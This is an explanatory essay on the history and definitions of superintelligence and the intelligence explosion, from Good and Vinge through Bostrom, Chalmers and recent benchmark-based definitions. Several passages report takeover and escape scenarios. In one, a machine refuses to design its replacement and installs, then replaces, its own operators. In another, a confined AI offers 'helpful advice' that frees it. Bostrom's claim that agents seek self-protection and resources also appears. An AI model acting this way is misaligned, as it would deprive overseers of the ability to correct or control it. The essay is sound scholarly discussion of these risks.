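# Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion in AI safety thought

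## Where the idea came from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. Since the 1960s, writers on artificial intelligence have tied artificial superintelligence (ASI) to a second idea, the intelligence explosion, which is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that would begin once AI systems could improve AI systems. Either could happen without the other. Human researchers might reach superintelligence slowly, and AI might speed up AI research for a while without producing anything superhuman. But the people who made the subject famous, above all the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued for the two together and worried as a result that humans would lose control of what they had built.

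Most accounts of an intelligence explosion include a stage of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are large webs of simple numerical units. Developers train these networks instead of writing their behaviour line by line. A program gives the network examples or tasks, measures how far each output falls short, and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the next output scores a little better. Training uses compute, the field's word for calculation. Developers measure compute in operations and pay for the chips and electricity it requires. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. This is separate from making the system capable, because training reinforces whatever scores well, which may differ from what the makers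 wanted.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The fear that machines will overtake people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the danger, starts with the English novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and wanted every one of them destroyed. The mathematician John von Neumann later described a mechanism. In lectures of 1949, he proposed a threshold of complexity below which automata can build only automata simpler than themselves, and above which each can build a more complex one in a process that can become explosive. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, warned that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as saying that even if humans kept the machine subservient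 by switching off the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled."

In June 1959, I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, wrote a report for IBM on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once someone had designed a good enough machine, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result might be "a Utopia or … the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

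Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) set out the steps to an "explosive" development in science, meaning one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would take many times more spending, but getting from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, in which case he thought people should let it enlarge itself instead. Rival machines might also come into conflict, so he thought there should eventually be only one, under the United Nations.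 He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but judged it "odds on" that it did not.

In a widely quoted passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that the machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

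Later writers often drop Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an online reference entry, leaves it out by ending his sentence at "make". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a 2013 book, points out that quotations also tend to lose the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Without the condition and that sentence, the passage reads as a neutral prediction rather than a gamble by a man who thought humanity needed the machine and did not know how to control it. The condition is also odd, because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would have to be docile before they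 knew how.

Good was still worried in 1970, when, as Muehlhauser records, he proposed an association to study the implications. He explained that an off switch might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. By 1998 he had become pessimistic. In a biographical note for an IEEE Computer Society award, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected the word "survival" in that first sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

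### Vinge and the Extropians

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supplied the name under which the idea first spread, the technological singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

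Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. Von Neumann had used the word in conversation about accelerating technology, but Vinge considered the arrival of minds greater than human essential. He argued that animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would outpace humans by a similar margin, and they would go on to make more intelligent successors on a shorter time scale. Vinge based his predicted date mostly on the steady growth of computer hardware. He acknowledged that a minority of researchers suspected single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and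 the Singularity might never happen.

Vinge quoted Good with the condition intact, but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He did not think confinement would work. He compared it to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. He thought bans would fail too, because each advance brought such a large economic and military advantage that a law would merely ensure that someone else got there first.

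These ideas found an audience on the Extropians' mailing list, which opened in 1991. The Extropians were a libertarian wing of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits. They looked to superintelligence to help end disease and death and to carry humanity into space, according to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. Muehlhauser credits the list with many ideas that Bostrom and another subscriber, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later developed in public. Bostrom joined the list in 1996, as a graduate student at the London School of Economics, and a year later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, a more academic group.

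In an entry of *FAQ* that he posted to the list in August 1998, Bostrom (1998) repeated the claim about the last invention without any condition. He remarked that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, by augmenting their brains or uploading their minds to computers. Yet he also wrote that "the big question" was how to make superintelligence benefit humans rather than harm them, and he asked for economists, philosophers, military strategists and legislators to work on it.

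### Bostrom's first forecast

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), written in 1997, outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, with one part about hardware and the other about software.

Bostrom estimated the hardware needed from how much the brain computes. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses, which carry signals about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal. Multiplying these and rounding gives 10¹⁷ operations per second. Bostrom treated this as an upper bound, because large groups of neurons often fire together and much of the signaling is redundant. His lower figure, 10¹⁴ operations per second, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the human retina with computer programs that perform similar edge detection and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer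 of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about six doublings short of Moravec's figure. At one doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024.

The software was to come from neuroscience. Researchers would work out the brain's learning rules and starting structure, copy them into a machine and let it learn as a child does. He was encouraged by experiments on newborn ferrets. When the hearing area of the cortex lost its normal input, it became sensitive to visual features, which suggested that evolution had not hard-wired each region in too much detail to copy. His "wild guess" was that neuroscience would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

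He then argued that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly, because AIs would help to build better AIs. Faster chips alone would double a human-level program's thinking speed every 18 months, and one program could copy another's skills without repeating the training. He wrote that whether anyone could guarantee a superintelligence's obedience, or even its harmlessness, was "a contentious topic", and he thought people would probably build one without a guarantee.

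Bostrom's hardware forecast held up better than his software forecast. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which was within his forecast window and above Moravec's low estimate of the brain's computing power, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI had come with it. Hardware that powerful was evidently not enough to produce general AI. On the software side, Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's internal numbers, would scale beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and they did not need the detailed understanding of the brain that he was waiting for.

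In 2008 Bostrom added that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that one could also outline a case against expecting superintelligence by 2033. All things considered, he put the chance of it below 50 per cent, so the paper was not quite a prediction.

Bostrom did not coin the word "superintelligence". Merriam-Webster dates it to about 1822. In *Superintelligence* (2024), Nerlich traced it through the *Oxford English Dictionary* and a newspaper database and found that it first referred to God. By about 1876 it could mean unusually great intelligence in general, and a 1981 news item anticipated a debate on "creating superintelligence" in machines. Vinge used the word in 1993 and distinguished "weak" superhumanity, which is merely faster than a human mind, from "strong" superhumanity, which is better in kind. He explained the difference by asking whether a dog's mind running at high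 speed would ever reach a human insight. Bostrom made the same distinction in 1998, using the same example. He also contributed a definition that others could argue with. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, whatever its physical make-up, and expressly excluded companies and the scientific community.

### From hope to warning

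Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer born in 1979, proposed that an explosion could start with a much less capable machine than Good's, which had to surpass people at everything before it designed its successor. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" needed only to understand and rewrite its own design well enough that each version could produce a better one, and it would reach general superhuman ability at the end of the process. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up the development of such a system.

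The institute soon reversed its purpose. Its early plan had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also arrive at good values. Once Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, every benefit the Extropians had hoped for depended on the goals people built into the AI beforehand, and a fast explosion would leave little time to correct a mistake. He tried to design those goals in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he argued that a powerful AI could destroy humanity without malice, simply because its goals did not include human welfare.

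Bostrom's thinking was moving in the same direction. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's whole future, and he argued that even a tiny reduction in such a risk would outweigh almost any other good, because the future might hold so many lives. According to Khatchadourian, in 2005 the Singularity Institute began to operate from Silicon Valley, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published the bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, which was still hopeful, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Good had already written a warning in 1959, but now some of the people who most wanted superintelligence thought that the default result would be a disaster, and had set up organisations to work on the problem.

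AI researchers mostly stayed away. After repeated disappointments, their field had retreated from the goal of building a general mind, and asking what would happen if it succeeded seemed pointless. One exception was Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who was elected president of the field's main professional association in 2007. Horvitz had known Good, who used to call his notions "partly baked ideas", and was bemused to see one of them "studied with a silver pointer" like scripture. But he still convened a meeting at Asilomar in California to consider it. Most of the participants were sceptical. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped organise the panel, told Khatchadourian that the general view was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

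### The 2014 book

At the time of that meeting, Bostrom was writing a book about existential risks of every kind. The chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into a separate file, and Oxford University Press published the result in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a protector, and put off the question of how to tame it.

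*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, summarizes the argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares several routes to superintelligence, including genetic enhancement and computer emulation of human brains, and judges AI the most plausible because people can copy and edit a digital mind and give it more memory and processing power. He thinks takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, could well be fast or moderately fast, and that a single project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world. Those goals could be almost anything, since high intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Yet agents with very different aims would have similar reasons to protect themselves and gather resources. Bostrom concludes that catastrophe is the likely default unless the designers take great care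 over the system's goals. He spends much of the rest of the book on possible safeguards, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and finds most of the intuitive ones surprisingly dangerous.

The book does not predict when superintelligence will arrive. After surveying expert opinion, Bostrom wrote that human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later, and that superintelligence might follow fairly soon after. He also did not rule out a slow takeoff. He warned that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and added in a note that he did not know which ones. He argued that making such a system safe might take so long that the work should start well before anyone knew when it would be needed.

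Unusually for a dense work of philosophy, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. Musk, who in his recommendation on Twitter called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", also gave $10 million for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million went to a centre that Bostrom directed. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian that the whole debate was really about religion.

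Brundage thought that much of the hostile press had missed the point. Newspaper critics listed what the AI of 2015 could not do, which does not answer someone who accepts that the danger may be decades away. He judged that Bostrom had refuted the view that the risk could safely be ignored, but had offered few concrete proposals for governments or companies. He considered the question of an intelligence explosion unsettled. The economist Robin Hanson could not see how one project would outrun the rest of the world, the researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more effort reliably speeds up technical progress, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected that complexity might limit machines as it limits human brains.

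The title still caught on. Nerlich found that "superintelligence" was rare in Google's count of words in printed books until about 2014, then rose steeply.

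## What counts as superintelligence

Definitions of "superintelligence" differ on whom a machine must outperform, at how many things, and by how much. Two researchers can therefore agree on everything a machine can do but disagree on whether it is superintelligent.

### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom's 1998 definition required a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, which rules out a machine that excels only at calculation. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. He excluded the scientific community because it is not an intellect. The scientific community can do things that no individual can, but it performs much worse than one brain in many fields, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

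Bostrom's example of weak superintelligence, which is only faster than a human mind, was a person's mind copied onto a computer and run a thousand times faster. The copy would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a day as the original, and the outside world would seem to it to move a thousand times slower. Bostrom warned that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

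In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest", and he replaced the weak and strong kinds with three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example was an emulated brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so well that the whole vastly outperforms any existing group or mind across many general fields. Bostrom's definition now included groups, but today's companies and scientific communities fall far short of it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The usual illustration is the gap between people and other animals.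 A million chimpanzees thinking at a million times their normal speed would still not write a physics textbook. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so in the long run it might matter little which came first.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Bostrom's definitions depend on comparing a system with people and judging which fields count. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid both in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that definition as a formula.

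In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are badly biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter argued that this simple exchange can represent almost any game, problem or test. An agent's universal intelligence is then

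Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward can never exceed 1.
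- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally in an average. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer on an intelligence test, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k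 + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

A system's universal intelligence score depends mainly on how wide a range of environments it does well in. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

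The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical construction of Hutter's. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, weighted as above. It drops or downgrades the environments that fit its observations badly, predicts the results of each course of action in those that remain, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Even if K were known, the calculation over all possible futures would be far too large to carry out.

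Engineers can approximate AIXI from below, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the score into a usable test, which they described as "not straightforward". Using the score to define superintelligence is harder still, because nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter pointed out that much of the brain specialises in handling input from the human senses, and wondered whether people would do so well against some learning algorithms. The formula can therefore rank two agents by intelligence in principle, but it sets no score above which an agent counts as superintelligent.

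*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify how those environments are weighted. A different weighting could reverse the ranking of two agents.

### Beating every person, or beating a whole field

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", went back to comparing machines with people. They graded performance by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. At the top level, Superhuman, the system "outperforms 100% of humans". The chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence,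 are already Superhuman, but both are narrow. Morris and colleagues reserve the term ASI for a system that is Superhuman on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Such a system might also do things no human can, like decoding thoughts from brain signals.

This bar is lower than Bostrom's in one respect. A machine slightly better than the world's best lawyer, chemist and translator would pass, whereas Bostrom wanted a great margin. The bar is also hard to apply because Morris and colleagues supplied no benchmark and did not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that nobody has set a procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 criticism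 by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general and proposed five grades of generality instead.

Three years later, another Google DeepMind team, which included Legg and Hutter, set a much stricter standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) required a superintelligence to outdo large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field, spend ten years on a single problem, for a total of at least 100,000 years of labour. The superintelligence must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

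The imagined experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without that restriction, the standard would rise as better tools made people more capable. The experts could even meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. Because the comparison is with groups, Genewein and colleagues also don't have to decide whether a million copies of one program running at once are one system or many. Bostrom would not count the scientific community as a superintelligence in 1998, but they made something like it the standard a superintelligence must exceed. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI has talked of a higher standard, a system more intelligent than all humans put together.

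Genewein and colleagues considered calling a system superintelligent once help from a large group of humans could no longer improve its work. They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition partly because it might set the bar much higher, and partly because readers might conclude that people had become unnecessary, even though people would still have to direct such a system towards anything they found worthwhile.

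None of these definitions requires a superintelligence to improve itself or to arrive quickly. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), however, includes a rate of self-improvement in its definition. Under that definition, a system that doesn't improve itself can't be a superintelligence, so whether a superintelligence would improve itself is no longer an open question.

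Even a superintelligence that met the strict bar would be far from omnipotent. It could not send signals faster than light, and its computation would use energy. To learn how a drug affects people over five years, it might have to wait five years, unless it could simulate human bodies accurately enough. It would face the same logical limits as any computer, and it could not reliably predict a system it cannot measure precisely. Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits reveal little about which particular feats are possible. For example, nobody can work out from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

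### Testing GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test case because its abilities are so uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The model also contributed to a new result about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186.

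Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have already been exposed to those flaws, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39%. Astra also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. The lower scores show that the model often fails, but OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison, so they do not show that it does worse than people.

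The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, set a human baseline by testing the games on about 500 members of the public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software from OpenAI that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. In a run with this software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. With ARC Prize's standard software, which preserves only the notes the model chooses to keep, it scored 62.7%, well short of the human baseline.

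| Definition | What the system must do | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | No |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest | No |
| Legg–Hutter measure | Score highly across all computable environments; no threshold | Nobody can calculate its score |
| Morris and colleagues | Outperform every human on most non-physical tasks | In some narrow fields at most |
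| Genewein and colleagues | Outdo tens of thousands of experts on virtually all tasks, about ten times faster | No |

Astra is not broad enough to pass Bostrom's tests. Its results don't show superhuman wisdom or social skill, and when it plays with the standard software, it falls behind ordinary people at one kind of learning. It isn't a speed superintelligence either, because that would have to do everything a human intellect can do, only faster. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the clear weaknesses of today's models.

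The prime-number result comes closest to their own standard. Number theorists had moved the bound by six in over ten years, and the work with Astra moved it by another 54. But those mathematicians were not tens of thousands of people coordinating on one problem, and a superintelligence would have to outperform groups like that in virtually every field. For the Legg–Hutter measure, AIXI should be compared with the whole procedure by which OpenAI trained Astra rather than with the trained model, because AIXI is a method of learning.

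### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All these definitions assume that "smarter" has a clear meaning even when people and machines are good at different things. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which no human could do, and pocket calculators have long been better than everyone at arithmetic. Kelly also expected trade-offs between abilities, so that no mind could be the best at everything.

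Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised a related doubt in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argued that human reasoning is bound up with emotion, the body and culture, and that nothing in psychology shows that pure intelligence could be separated from them and increased. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the "human level" machines are supposed to pass is also undefined, because people differ in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining them.

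François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the field was wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from the old. On this view, a student who learns chess in a weekend may be more intelligent than a program that plays better after millions of games.

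Chollet's definition also has the problem of adding things up, because efficiency depends on which input one counts. Astra needed few actions to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, but its 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Scores also depend on the human baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best player on each level and later switched to the median player, which slightly raised the scores of both people and machines. Such a benchmark can also become outdated quickly. Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often has neither.

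A mind that is ahead in every ability that matters ranks first however those abilities are weighted, so the ranking does not require a single scale of intelligence. This is a good reply to Kelly where superintelligence is concerned. Suppose a person scores 10 in each of law, medicine and negotiation, and a machine scores 30, 25 and 20. Someone who cares mostly about law and someone who cares mostly about negotiation will give the machine different totals, but both will rank it first. Bostrom describes such a case when he requires a great margin in virtually all domains. Kelly's trade-offs may prevent any one design from achieving that lead, but a system could also consist of many specialised programs that pass each job to the best of them.

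The reply does not work for uneven machines. If the machine scored 30, 30 and 5, most people would rank it first, but anyone who gave negotiation more than four-fifths of the weight would rank it second. Current systems are uneven in this way, which is why arguments about whether one is "already smarter than us" don't get settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a method that scores systems against a range of human mental abilities and gives GPT-5, a model from 2025, 57%. That average does not show GPT-5's severe weakness in long-term memory.

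### Why "accelerating" depends on the measure

Ranking minds is also easier than measuring how far apart they are. A claim that AI is improving faster and faster needs such measurements, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people pay too little attention to where the numbers come from. Ord (2026) illustrates this problem with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Chess players have Elo ratings, and computer chess has improved roughly in a straight line when measured in Elo points. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the underlying model each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. So a program that gains a steady 100 points a year against an opponent who never improves, starting level, would progress like this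 if one ignores draws:

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo column shows steady progress, the odds column shows exponential growth, and the last column shows progress slowing to a halt. All three describe the same program playing the same games, and Ord finds it unclear whether chess AI has really improved linearly or exponentially.

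General measures of AI have the same problem, and there is less agreement about which scale is the natural one. Ord's other example is reliability, which an engineer might measure as the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake, or as the percentage of answers it gets right. As the system approaches perfection, the time between mistakes grows towards infinity while the percentage rises slowly to 100. Someone who plotted only the first measure could announce an explosion in intelligence, even if the system had only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task and might still be unable to learn a new job.

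Whether progress is speeding up depends on the scale used to measure it, so anyone who says that AI is accelerating has to say what they measured and why that scale is the one that matters. Some other conclusions hold when the scale changes. For example, if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, which Ord uses in his analysis of runaway growth.

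## The argument that AI would improve itself without limit

Good argued that an intelligence explosion would occur because an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones in turn. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explained how the first step leads to the second. If a machine is better at design than people are, it can design something more intelligent than anything people could design. Since people designed the machine, its product will be more intelligent than it is.

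This still does not establish that there would be an explosion, because each machine can improve on the last for ever while the total gain stays small. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its maker, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started it. Good's argument therefore also needs the premise, which he did not state, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence.

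A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much depends on that premise with an argument that may be a parody, which Chalmers retells in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The wording closely copies Good's, but hardly anyone would expect the explosion. Chalmers pointed out that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the brain's capacity may limit the gains. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects this one has to explain why designing AI is different.

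### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" was his term for superintelligence, which he placed at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
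3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow, because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in a piece for the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers would not define his three kinds of AI. The paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice.

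To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so its appearance on Earth could have taken extraordinary luck.

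The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more exactly does not make the simulation more intelligent either. Machine learning does seem extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent could reply that human intelligence is close to a maximum, or that people's ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level, but Chalmers found neither reply very plausible.

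Good's unstated premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, supports the third step. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It needs to hold for only one type of system that people can build, and only for a limited time. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would be enough for a hundredfold increase, and the thesis could fail after that without affecting the conclusion.

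Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis, but he answered it only briefly. He wrote that among humans, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit, Chalmers answered that his definitions required every gain to be at least a fixed size. This keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether gains of that size would continue. Chalmers called proportionality "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

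The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity only partly weakens the argument. Chalmers showed that the argument also works for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, provided that people can build systems better at it than they are. Better programs would then write still better programs. Other abilities would improve too if they correlated closely enough with programming ability. He thought this was more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. Even if a better programmer were no happier, it might be better at creating happy systems.

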